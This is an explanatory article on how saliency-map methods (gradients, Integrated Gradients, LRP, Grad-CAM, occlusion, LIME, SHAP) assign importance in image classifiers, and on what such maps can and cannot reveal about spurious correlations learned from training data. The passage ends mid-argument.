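# What saliency maps show when an image classifier has learned spurious correlations

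## How a saliency map is computed

A saliency map, also called an attribution map or heatmap, gives each pixel or region of an image a score for how much it mattered to a model's output. Software usually draws the scores as colours over the image. Most saliency maps are made for image classifiers, programs that label photographs with words such as "horse" or "lighthouse". People tend to read the highlighted region, where the scores are highest, as the model's reason for its answer, and they worry when it falls on snow or a hospital tag instead of the object. Whether they are right to do so depends first on what the scores measure, and the half a dozen methods in common use do not all measure the same quantity.

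### The classifier and its scores

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. In this literature, the classifier is nearly always a neural network, which is a stack of layers made up of units called neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer below, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a nonlinear function. This function is usually the ReLU, which keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero. The top layer returns one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. Many networks then use softmax to convert the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

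During training, an algorithm runs labelled images through the network and adjusts the weights bit by bit so that the right labels score higher. Developers then measure accuracy on a test set of labelled images not used in training. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) trained a network on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, with a label for each photograph but no outline of where the object was. Their network put a wrong label first on 39.7 per cent of its held-out images, slightly better than a comparable earlier network.

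Real networks have millions of weights, so a toy model is easier to follow. Suppose a "horse" classifier has only two inputs. The input *animal* is 1 if the photograph contains a horse-like animal and 0 if not; *tag* is 1 if there is a small copyright tag in the corner and 0 if not. The score is

$$S = 2 \times \text{animal} + 3 \times \text{tag}.$$

The tag is realistic, since *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Samek and Müller, 2019) describes a prize-winning classifier that recognised horses by a copyright watermark. A photograph with both horse and tag scores 5, and the same photograph without the tag scores 2. The formula is the whole model, so any disagreement between two saliency maps of it must come from the methods used to make them.

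### Sensitivity at one point

The oldest of the methods here uses the gradient, the list of rates at which the score changes as each input changes slightly. In the toy model the gradient is (2, 3), simply the two weights. A deep network has no single weight per pixel, but near a given image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it:

$$S_c(I) \approx w^{\top} I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}.$$

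Here $S_c$ is the score for class $c$, and $w$ acts as the weights. Backpropagation, which also supplies the gradients for training, computes all of $w$ in one backward pass. Simonyan and colleagues then took the absolute value of each entry and, for colour images, kept the largest of the three channel values at each pixel. A high value at a pixel means that a small change to that pixel would change the class score a lot.

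The gradient measures how sensitive the score is to each input, so the map can highlight a feature's location even when the feature is absent. Removing the tag from the photograph doesn't change the toy model's gradient, which is still (2, 3), so the map still highlights the empty corner. The calculation is right, because putting a tag there would raise the score by 3.

Gradients of deep networks are also noisy. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) fed successive video frames of a weightlifter to VGG-16, a widely used image network, and tracked the score for "barbell". The gradient fluctuated much faster from frame to frame than the score did. A common remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over many copies of the image, each with a little random noise added.

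### Dividing up the score

Multiply each entry of the gradient by the input itself and the result is a different quantity:

$$R_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}.$$

The toy model again gives (2, 3) when the tag is present, but it gives (2, 0) when the tag is absent, which makes that corner of the map dark. Two correct calculations therefore produce different maps for the same model and photograph. The values (2, 0) add up to 2, the model's score for that photograph, while the gradient's values (2, 3) do not add up to the score.

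Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with an investment example. Suppose future capital is 1.05 times the amount in one investment plus 10 times the amount in another. An extra dollar adds more to future capital if it goes into the second. But if the investor holds $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the first contributes $105,000 of the final sum and the second only $10,000. Both rankings are correct, since one measures the effect of an extra dollar and the other measures how much each investment contributes to the total.

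Like the gradient itself, gradient times input can miss an input's importance because it measures the network's sensitivity at only one point. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a one-input network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input gets a score of zero, even though changing it to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Something similar could happen in a classifier that already has more than enough evidence for "horse".

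Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline $x'$, an image that stands for the absence of everything (often plain black), and moves in a straight line to the actual image $x$, averaging the gradient on the way:

$$R_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

For the flat example with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average gradient is ½ and the distance is 2, so the input gets a score of 1, the full change in the output. In general, the scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, the output for the image minus the output for the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to come within 5 per cent of the integral,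 and they recommend checking that the scores add up to the difference in outputs.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, reaches a division of the score by another road. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, begin with the class score at the top of the network and hand it down layer by layer, on the condition that the total stays the same:

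$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_k R_k^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_d R_d^{(1)}.$$

$R$ stands for "relevance", and the last sum runs over the pixels. A neuron $k$ splits its relevance among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each of them contributed:

$$R_{i\leftarrow k} = R_k \cdot \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}},$$

where $a_i$ is the activity of neuron $i$ and $w_{ik}$ the weight of its connection to $k$. Each neuron then adds up the shares it gets from above and splits the total again. In the toy model the score of 5 splits into 5 × 2/5 = 2 for the animal and 5 × 3/5 = 3 for the tag. Without the tag there is a score of 2 to share out, and all of it goes to the animal. In a network with bias terms the biases can absorb some of the relevance, so the pixel scores may fall short of the total.

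Different rules can satisfy conservation and still divide the score differently. If the tag has a weight of −1, it counts against "horse", and the score with both present is 1. The proportional rule returns 2 for the animal and −1 for the tag. A rule that splits the score by absolute size returns ⅔ and ⅓. Both pairs add up to 1, but in the second the tag appears as evidence for a horse. Bach and colleagues warn about a rule of the second kind and define LRP as a set of constraints that more than one procedure can meet.

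Ancona and colleagues prove that the basic LRP rule is equivalent to gradient times input for a network built only from ReLUs. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) derives the same identity for linear layers from the chain rule. The identity holds when the stabiliser ε, a small number that keeps the rule's denominator away from zero, is zero or negligible. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) uses a fairly large ε of 0.1, which reduces the relevance passed through neurons with small sums and gives smoother results. Users of LRP on images often prefer variants that favour positive contributions in the lower layers, and the identity does not hold for those variants.

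Grad-CAM stops before it gets to the pixels. The networks it explains are convolutional: their lower layers slide small filters across the image, and each filter produces a feature map, a coarse grid showing where its pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer and weight each by the average gradient of the class score over its $Z$ cells:

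$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big).$$

Suppose the horse classifier has one feature map that is active where the animal is and another that is active where the tag is, and adds them with weights 2 and 3. Then $L^c$ is 2 in the animal's cell and 3 in the tag's cell. Removing the tag empties its feature map, so its cell drops to 0. In networks that only average the last feature maps and weight them, the cells before the ReLU sum to the class score, up to a constant. With more layers on top, Grad-CAM is a linear approximation, and the sum is not guaranteed to match the score.

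### Hiding parts of the image

It is also possible to leave the inside of the network alone, cover part of the image and see what happens to the output. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) is an early source for this test, which goes by the name of occlusion. The score of a region is the drop in output when a patch covers it:

$$R_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with region } i \text{ hidden}).$$

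In the toy model, hiding the animal lowers the score from 5 to 3, and hiding the tag lowers it from 5 to 2, so the drops are again 2 and 3. If the image has no tag, covering the corner doesn't change the score.

LIME hides several regions at a time. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, cut the image into superpixels, patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and create many versions of it with random superpixels greyed out. They run every version through the classifier and fit a linear model $g$ that predicts the output from the list $z'$ of superpixels still visible, choosing $g$ to minimise

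$$\sum_{z,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2.$$

The weight $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as the altered image $z$ gets further from the original, so the fit depends mostly on images close to the original. The coefficients of $g$ are the region scores, and a cap on their number keeps the result readable; one image example used a cap of ten superpixels. The four possible versions in the toy model have scores 5, 2, 3 and 0, and a linear model with coefficients 2 and 3 fits them perfectly.

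Kernel SHAP keeps the procedure and changes the weights. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, wanted the coefficients to be Shapley values, a way of sharing a joint payoff that comes from game theory. The Shapley value of a region is the amount it adds to the output when it appears, averaged over every order in which the regions could appear. With $M$ regions, of which $s$ are visible, the weight that yields these values is

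$$\pi(s) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)}.$$

With ten regions, a version that shows one region gets 70 times the weight of a version that shows five. The full and empty images get infinite weight, which forces the region scores to add up exactly to the difference between the classifier's outputs for those two images. LIME uses rule-of-thumb weights, and its region scores generally don't add up to that difference.

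When zero represents a missing pixel, all these methods give the same scores for the toy model because it is linear. Ancona and colleagues prove that gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, the basic LRP rule and one-at-a-time occlusion coincide on linear models. They also prove that on any other model, none of these methods can correctly predict the effect of removing pixels for every possible group, because one score per pixel can't capture how pixels interact.

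A small change to the example makes the methods give different results. Suppose the classifier responds only to the combination, so that the score is the smaller of *animal* and *tag*, and the animal has strength 1 and the tag strength 3. The score is 1. Hiding either one reduces it to 0, so occlusion credits each with 1, and the credits add up to twice the score. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the animal, because the animal is always the smaller of the two along the straight path from zero. Shapley values give each a half. Sundararajan and colleagues, who use this function, admit that preferring one of the last two answers is "somewhat subjective". Such disagreements are common in practice. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) reports a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same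 prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean an identical ordering.

### Choices that change the picture

Even after choosing a method, the user has to choose its settings. The most consequential is probably the baseline, the values that stand in for missing pixels. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) treats it as an adjustable setting and shows that each choice makes its own assumptions about what it means for a pixel to be missing. Black is the usual choice for photographs. But Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's averaged gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline, which is zero for a black pixel on a black baseline. As *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2020) points out, white pixels then get large scores and black ones get very small scores, even when the object is black. *Improving Interpretability in Medical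 Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) reports this problem in skin cancer images, where a black baseline assigns almost no importance to a dark lesion, which is what a dermatologist would look at. Alternatives include random noise, a blurred copy of the image and the average training image, but *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) finds no general solution among the proposals so far.

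Suppose that in the toy model half of all photographs contain the animal and half, independently, contain the tag. For a linear model with independent inputs, Lundberg and Lee's formula reduces to each input's weight times the difference between its value and its average.

| Calculation | Tag present (animal, tag) | Tag absent (animal, tag) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Gradient times input | 2, 3 | 2, 0 |
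| SHAP, compared with the average photograph | 1, 1.5 | 1, −1.5 |

When the image is compared with the average photograph, a missing tag counts as evidence against "horse". The map again highlights the empty corner, this time in the colour for negative scores.

A saliency map also depends on the choice of class, because it is computed for one score and an image has a score for every class. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju and colleagues obtain a map over the cat for "tiger cat" and a map over the dog for "boxer". Samek and Müller add that one can also ask why the label is "car" and not "truck", which means explaining the difference between two scores. If the toy classifier also had a "cow" score of 2 × animal, the difference between "horse" and "cow" would be 3 × tag, and the animal would not appear in the map. Softmax probabilities also involve a comparison between classes,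 since the probability of one class goes up when the scores of the others go down. For that reason, Simonyan and colleagues preferred the raw scores when they generated images typical of a class.

A signed map conventionally marks parts that raise the score in red and parts that lower it in blue. The original gradient map uses absolute values, so a tag with a weight of −3 would look exactly like one with a weight of +3. The ReLU in Grad-CAM removes negative regions instead. Keeping the signs is more informative in principle, but Ancona and colleagues found that on Inception V3, a large photograph classifier, the gradient-based methods often produced the wrong signs, which filled the maps with fine-grained noise.

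Saliency methods differ in resolution. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the Grad-CAM grid is 14 by 14 cells, so on an image 224 pixels wide, each cell covers a square of 16 by 16 pixels. Software stretches the grid smoothly over the image, which gives the highlighted region its soft outline. Occlusion maps are also coarse, and they depend on the patch size. In an example from Ancona and colleagues, the map concentrated on the main subject only with larger patches. Integrated Gradients works pixel by pixel, but its maps are harder to read. Samek and colleagues used the size of the compressed image file as a rough measure of how much a viewer has to take in, and on VGG-16 the Integrated Gradients files were about eight times as large as the occlusion files.

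A fine-resolution map also exaggerates the importance of small features. Suppose the horse's 2 points are spread evenly over 10,000 pixels and the tag's 3 points over 300. Each tag pixel then scores 50 times as high as each horse pixel, so the tag looks bright and the horse is barely visible, although the tag's total contribution is only 1.5 times the horse's.

### Places without names

Sarpong and Commey conclude that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method" and want authors to report the baseline and other settings along with the map. Even with those settings reported, the map only scores locations in the image and doesn't identify what matters at each one. Selvaraju and colleagues noticed this in their own picture of a cat. Grad-CAM located the cat but did not show why the network had chosen "tiger cat" over another kind of cat. When they combined Grad-CAM with a finer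 gradient-based map, the result highlighted the stripes, but a human viewer still had to recognise them as stripes.

Some image properties are not confined to any region. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", and no selection of superpixels can express that because the tone is everywhere. Other methods score directions in the network's internal activity that correspond to a colour or a material, but the user has to decide in advance which concepts to look for. Pixel scores also don't contain the rule that combines the parts. Sundararajan and colleagues say that their work does not address interactions between inputs or the logic of the network.

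The second input is named "tag" in the toy model's formula, but a real network has no such names. If the saliency map for a horse photograph is bright in one corner, the network could be responding to lettering there or to any pale rectangle near the edge of the frame. Only a network that responds to pale rectangles would make the same error on a white fence post.

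## What a saliency map can be right or wrong about

The same saliency map can be accurate by one standard and wrong by another. Researchers who evaluate these maps use "ground truth" to mean three different things: the outline of the object, the parts of the image that the model's output depends on, and whatever in the world makes the label correct.

A classifier that distinguishes wolves from huskies might label a photograph of a wolf in snow "wolf" entirely because of the snow. The features that actually distinguish this animal from a husky might be the shape of its head and the length of its legs. In that case, a map that covers the whole animal evenly matches its outline, but it misses the snow and highlights the fur on the animal's back, which a husky also has, as strongly as the head. A map of the snow correctly shows what the classifier used but marks no part of the animal. A map of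 the head and legs correctly shows what distinguishes the animal from a husky, but it leaves out most of the outline and highlights two features that the classifier doesn't use.

### Scoring maps against an outline

Evaluators often choose the outline because a person can draw it. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) points out that nobody can mark what a model relied on, although annotators can mark where a target is. If a classifier uses the surroundings, scoring a map by its overlap with the outline penalises it for showing them faithfully.

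Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (*Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, 2026) measured overlap and faithfulness separately. They trained networks to recognise three types of brain tumour in 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients, on which radiologists had outlined the tumours. One network was trained in the ordinary way, and the other had an extra objective that rewarded it for producing Grad-CAM maps that stayed consistent when images were flipped or cropped. With the extra objective, the brightest pixel of the map fell inside the tumour in 36 per cent of images, compared with 27 per cent without it, and the share of the map's total score inside the tumour was 18 per cent, compared with 11 per cent.

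The faithfulness tests gave no such clear result. Restoring pixels to a baseline image in order of their scores favoured the new network (0.78 against 0.73). Deleting pixels in the same order favoured the ordinary one (0.36 against 0.41, where lower is better), and removing whole regions gave 0.57 for both. These differences are no larger than the spread between the five data splits, and the study used a single random seed. The results therefore show that overlap can improve without a clear gain in faithfulness, but they don't establish that faithfulness stayed the same.

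The pituitary tumours are unusual because both networks recognised more than 94 per cent of them, yet the brightest pixel fell inside the tumour in fewer than 13 per cent of images. Judged against the tumour outlines, these maps are poor. But earlier work had shown that tumour type in this dataset can be predicted from information outside the tumour, so the maps may accurately show that the networks use this information.

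Developers also use the outline to judge the model, assuming that a good classifier relies on the object rather than the background. Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on computer-generated images of German traffic signs in *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*. One problem with it is that a sign's shape helps to identify it, and a network can find the shape only by distinguishing the sign from its background. The saliency map of a network that has learned well may therefore show some importance just outside the outline. The researchers conclude that background importance can reflect properties of the data and the task as well as how well the network has learned.

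### Two meanings of "the model's reason"

A reason for a label can be what explains it or what would justify it. The snow explains why the imagined classifier labeled the photograph "wolf", but the animal's head and legs are what would justify that label. The label is correct, even though the snow doesn't support it. A model that gets its right answers on a test set by using spurious cues is called a Clever Hans predictor, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic.

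The terms "faithful" and "plausible" correspond roughly to these meanings. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an interpretation faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. They were writing about language models, but the terms also apply to images. A faithful map shows what explains the output, while a plausible map shows what a person would accept as a reason, usually something they believe would justify the label.

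A plausible map does not necessarily justify the classification, because people can be mistaken about what counts as good evidence for a label. Many people would accept a map that highlights the whole wolf, although most of what it covers is common to wolves and huskies. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes plausibility as the power to convince, whether or not the model was correct. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) cautions that a faithful explanation need not contain a correct argument for solving the task.

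Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness. People can't tell whether an interpretation is faithful, because "if they understood the model, interpretation would be unnecessary". They object even to checking whether explanations help people do their work. In their thought experiment, a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon do better with the system than without it because highlighted punctuation warns them of errors, but the highlights don't show how the model works. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) point out in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that experts may also reject a correct explanation because the model exploits a pattern they don't yet know.

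An example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin casts doubt on whether a saliency map shows a network's "reason" for a classification. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) prints two maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the class "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute", the ordinary concert flute. The maps look essentially the same. Rudin concludes that a user can know where a network finds its evidence without knowing what the network does with it.

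Matching saliency maps for "husky" and "flute" could both describe the network correctly, even though it would be absurd to justify both answers by the same highlighted region. Suppose the husky score is 2 × face and the flute score is −2 × face. A gradient map in absolute values is identical for the two classes, although the face counts for one and against the other. If the software rescales each map to its own brightest pixel, a flute score of 0.01 × face also produces the same map. The maps correctly show that both scores depend on the face, but they don't show why one class scored higher.

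A map of the difference between the two scores would come closer to explaining the classification, but according to *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025), most metrics for evaluating maps don't address such contrasts. Maps for different classes can differ more than they do in Rudin's example. In the photograph of a cat and a dog that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the two maps covered different animals, but each class had its own animal in that image. Rudin expects near-identical maps to be common because saliency maps tend to highlight edges. She objects to the habit of publishing only the map for the correct class, because it hides the problem.

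### From a highlight to a failure

People who find a highlight on snow or on a hospital tag usually conclude that the model is defective. Written out, the inference has five steps:

1. The map highlights a region.
2. The model's output depends on that region.
3. The model learned this dependence from a regularity in its training data.
4. The regularity is a spurious correlation.
5. The model will fail on images where the regularity doesn't hold.

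Only the highlight is visible in the map, and even that depends on the method, its settings and the chosen class.

For some of the most popular methods, a highlight is proven to be limited evidence that the model depends on that region, even though this looks like the safest inference to draw. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are complete, meaning the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline, and linear, meaning that if the model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the score it would get alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties. The paper proves that, for model classes as flexible as ordinary neural networks, a user of such a method can't be sure of doing better than random guessing about how the output responds to changes near the image.

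For example, suppose the output depends only on the brightness of one region. It is 0 when the region is black, rises to 3 at medium grey, falls to 1 at the region's actual brightness and keeps falling as the region gets brighter. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives the region a positive score of 1 − 0 = 1, even though brightening the region further would lower the output. If the output were 0 at the actual brightness instead, the score would be 0, even though any small change in brightness would change the output.

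The score of 1 correctly describes what would happen if the region turned black. But a model's dependence on a region is always relative to a particular change in that region, and the user may have a different change in mind. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding which change matters and then running the model on many altered versions of the image, which is a form of intervention test.

Even if the output changes in such a test when a grey patch covers the snow, the model may not have learned a link between snow and wolves. The patch makes the image unlike those in the training data, and networks can respond unpredictably to such images. The model might also use the region as a suppressor, a feature that is uninformative about the label but helps the model remove noise from an informative one. Supporting the third step requires counting how often snow appears with each label in the training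 data. A stronger check is to train a second model on data without the association and see whether the dependence disappears.

Whether the regularity is spurious depends on the task. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, define a spurious signal as one that encodes the label but has no meaningful connection to the process that generates the data. For example, a hospital tag on a hand X-ray has no clinical bearing on the patient's age. They leave it to domain experts to judge each case.

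Statistics alone can't settle whether a correlation is spurious, as *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) explains. A feature may cause the target, as a mutation causes a disease. The target may cause the feature, as a disease changes an organ, or both may have a common cause. A model can use the association equally well in all three cases. Context is especially hard to classify as spurious or not. Sielemann and colleagues placed traffic signs in their most likely surroundings, so that a wildlife warning stood beside a rural road. That association follows from German traffic regulations, and a driver might reasonably use it too.

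Predicting whether a model will fail requires evidence about the setting where it will be used. Clark and colleagues trained networks to tell cats from dogs with a watermark on 80 per cent of the dog photographs and 20 per cent of the cat photographs. They measured performance as the chance that a random dog photograph gets a higher dog score than a random cat photograph. It was 0.92 on new images with the same imbalance, 0.86 on images without watermarks and 0.79 on images where the watermark was equally common for both animals. The same learned cue therefore reduced performance about twice as much when the watermark was equally common as when it was absent.

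A shortcut may also be harmless. Clark and colleagues describe a genetic disposition that causes both the symptoms doctors use for diagnosis and a visible change in medical scans. The scan doesn't show the cause of the symptoms, but if both causal links are biologically stable, a model that uses the change could work well in other populations. Conversely, a model that depends only on legitimate features can fail when those features change.

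People also infer from a dark region that the model doesn't rely on it. This inference needs its own evidence, because a method could highlight only regions the model relies on and still miss others. Bilodeau and colleagues quote an analysis of clinical trials that treated Shapley values close to zero as proof that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on survival. The example with the grey region shows why that doesn't follow. An inspector who clears a medical model because the map is dark over the hospital tag makes the same inference. Experiments with planted cues have found maps that miss much of what a model learned.

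### A partial answer key

For a model trained on ordinary photographs, nobody has a correct answer to compare saliency maps with. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers can't directly observe a language model's decision process, so they use proxies that make different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions. Knowing the training data doesn't show which features a model uses. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) describe X-rays from a cancer centre that stamps the time in a corner. A model trained on them could use the timestamp, or it could use only medical signs, as doctors do. A map should highlight the timestamp only if the model uses it, but the images are the same either way, so they can't show which map is right.

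Researchers therefore plant cues. They add a mark to training images themselves, so that they know one thing the model could have learned. To make sure that the model has in fact learned it, Zhou and colleagues also tamper with the labels. In a task with two classes, they keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, and then add the mark according to the new labels. A classifier that ignores the mark can't expect an accuracy above

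$$p^* = \max(r,\, 1-r).$$

With $r$ = 0.5, the original content of the photographs gives no information about the labels, and the bound is 50 per cent. A model that reaches 95 per cent must be using the mark, since guessing would do that well on 200 test images less than once in $10^{43}$ attempts. With $r$ = 0.8, a model that reaches 90 per cent must use the mark to some extent, but it may also use the rest of the picture.

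The altered labels fix a flaw in earlier experiments. In one of these, every dog appeared on one kind of background and every bird on another, and the designers assumed that a correct map would highlight only the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on the same data and found that it was highly accurate when shown only the background and also when shown only the animal. The earlier test would therefore have penalized a map for highlighting the animal, even though the model could use the animal to classify the image.

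A saliency map can also be correct when it highlights an area with nothing in it. If a watermark appears at the top of images in one class and at the bottom in the other, a model can check only the top edge and treat a missing watermark there as evidence for the second class. Zhou and colleagues therefore accept highlights anywhere a mark could have appeared.

Adebayo and colleagues test reliance directly by adding the planted cue to images that the model had assigned to other classes. They measure the share of predictions that switch to the class associated with the cue, and call a model spurious if this share is above 0.85 and normal if it is below 0.1. A high share is good evidence that the model relies on the cue, but their ground truth for the saliency maps attributes the prediction entirely to the cue. A model that switches 90 per cent of the time might still use the bones in the X-ray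 when the tag is missing, or even alongside the tag.

Planting a cue also doesn't establish which part of it the model uses. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) give the example of a network that separates squares from circles, which might use the whole square, its straight sides or just its corners. In their demonstration, the designed features were objects in the centre and at the edge of the image, but a network reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training data using only the objects at the edge. A map that highlighted all the designed features would therefore have been wrong about that network.

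Zhang and colleagues skip training and set the weights by hand. Their main network, which has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, identifies the most common of several colours in an image. One part detects the colours, and the next counts the pixels of each. Every pixel of a counted colour has the same effect on the output, so the researchers know exactly which pixels a map should highlight. A method that fails on this network has a definite fault, but one that passes could still fail on other networks. The researchers also warn that results from hand-built networks alone might be biased.

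Another weakness is that artificial marks tend to stand out in the image whatever the model does. Clark and colleagues warn that this can inflate a method's score, because a method that highlights any conspicuous structure will find the marks. They call for planted cues that blend into the picture.

### True to the model or true to the data

So far, the aim has been a map that is faithful to the model. Haufe and colleagues argue that faithfulness, even if one could verify it, would not be enough for most of the purposes people have in mind. They complain that developers design an algorithm first and look for uses afterwards. The inventors of LIME, for instance, never defined which features would be correct to highlight, so the algorithm became its own definition of importance. Haufe and colleagues want developers to state the problem first, with a formal criterion for a correct answer. As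 a start they propose the statistical association property:

$$e_j \text{ indicates importance} \;\Rightarrow\; x_j \not\perp y.$$

Here $e_j$ is the score of feature $x_j$, $y$ is the true label, and the crossed-out symbol means that $x_j$ and $y$ are not statistically independent. A method may mark a feature as important only if the feature by itself carries some information about the label. Haufe and colleagues present this as a necessary condition for finding faults in models and data, for scientific discovery and for choosing interventions. They don't present it as sufficient.

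A saliency map can be faithful to the model and still highlight a feature that is unrelated to the outcome. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a good model uses age to correct the reading, which makes age a suppressor. A faithful map of this model highlights age, and a doctor could wrongly conclude that age is associated with the disease. Deletion tests don't expose this error, because removing age does make the model worse.

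The opposing position is older. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right choice depends on the application and that most applications call for a method that is true to the model. Their subject is the Shapley value, which requires an expected output for images in which only a set $S$ of features is known. There are two ways to fill in the rest:

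$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S] \quad\text{or}\quad v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)].$$

The observational version, on the left, fills in the unknown features with values that usually accompany the known ones. The interventional version, on the right, fills them in without regard to the known ones.

The two versions give different maps for the wolf classifier. Suppose it outputs 1 when a photograph contains snow and 0 otherwise, and that half of all photographs contain both a wolf and snow while the rest contain neither. The average output is 0.5, so the output for a photograph of a wolf in snow is 0.5 above average, and each version divides that 0.5 between the wolf and the snow. The interventional version gives all of it to the snow. In the observational version, revealing the wolf alone raises the expected output to 1, because snow always comes with it. Revealing the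 snow alone does the same, so each gets 0.25, and the map highlights the wolf even though the classifier ignores it.

Chen and colleagues found the same effect in health survey data from 25,535 people. The observational version gave importance to body mass index, although their model of mortality didn't include it. They then tried both versions on two practical problems. The first used a model of loan defaults. They moved each applicant's features to the average in order of importance, and the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk much faster. This result was almost certain, because the test measures changes in the model's output. The second was a biological problem, where it doesn't matter to a biologist which of several correlated genes a particular model used. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the observational ranking recovered more of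 the 40.

Researchers still disagree about which version to use. Sarpong and Commey report that one group of statisticians recommends the interventional version for almost all uses, while another prefers the observational one for risk management because the interventional version feeds the model combinations of features that never occur. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) rejects the choice between being true to the data and being true to the model, arguing that observational values are true to both. It still recommends interventional values in court and observational ones in a hospital.

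Chen and colleagues have the stronger argument when the user wants to know whether a classifier relies on snow, because a map that also credits the wolf makes a defective model look better than it is. The criterion of Haufe and colleagues wouldn't detect this error, because wolf and snow are both associated with the label. Their objection applies when the user goes on to infer, from the model's reliance on a feature, what regularity it has learned. Suppose a map shows that a hiring model depends on the applicant's sex. The model may treat sex as a sign of how well people will work, or it may use sex to remove its influence from another feature. An auditor needs the training data to find out which.

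## How a regularity in the training data becomes part of a classifier

Training aims for the lowest possible average error on the labelled images. Let $\ell$ measure how wrong the output is for one image. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The training algorithm then looks for a function $f$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big),$$

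where the sum runs over the $n$ training images $x_i$ and their labels $y_i$. This procedure is called empirical risk minimisation. The formula contains the image and the label, but nothing about which part of the image makes the label correct. Any cue that lowers the average error is useful, whether it is the shape of a horse's head or a mark in the corner. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives the example of a network that learns to separate waterbirds from landbirds: it receives only pictures and labels, with no definition of either kind of bird.

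### What a tag is worth

An invented example shows how much information a small mark can carry. Suppose 5 per cent of the photographs in a collection show horses, and a copyright tag appears on 20 per cent of the horse photographs and 0.1 per cent of the others. Out of 10,000 photographs, 500 show horses and 100 of those have a tag. Of the 9,500 others, nine or ten have a tag. In terms of odds,

$$\frac{P(\text{horse}\mid\text{tag})}{P(\text{other}\mid\text{tag})}=\frac{0.05}{0.95}\times\frac{0.20}{0.001}=\frac{1}{19}\times 200\approx 10.5,$$

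which is a probability of about 91 per cent. A missing tag multiplies the odds by only 0.80/0.999, or about 0.8, so the probability of a horse drops from 5 to 4 per cent.

A network also has the rest of the picture to go on. If the tag is unrelated to the rest of the picture within each class, it multiplies whatever odds the other evidence gives by the same factors:

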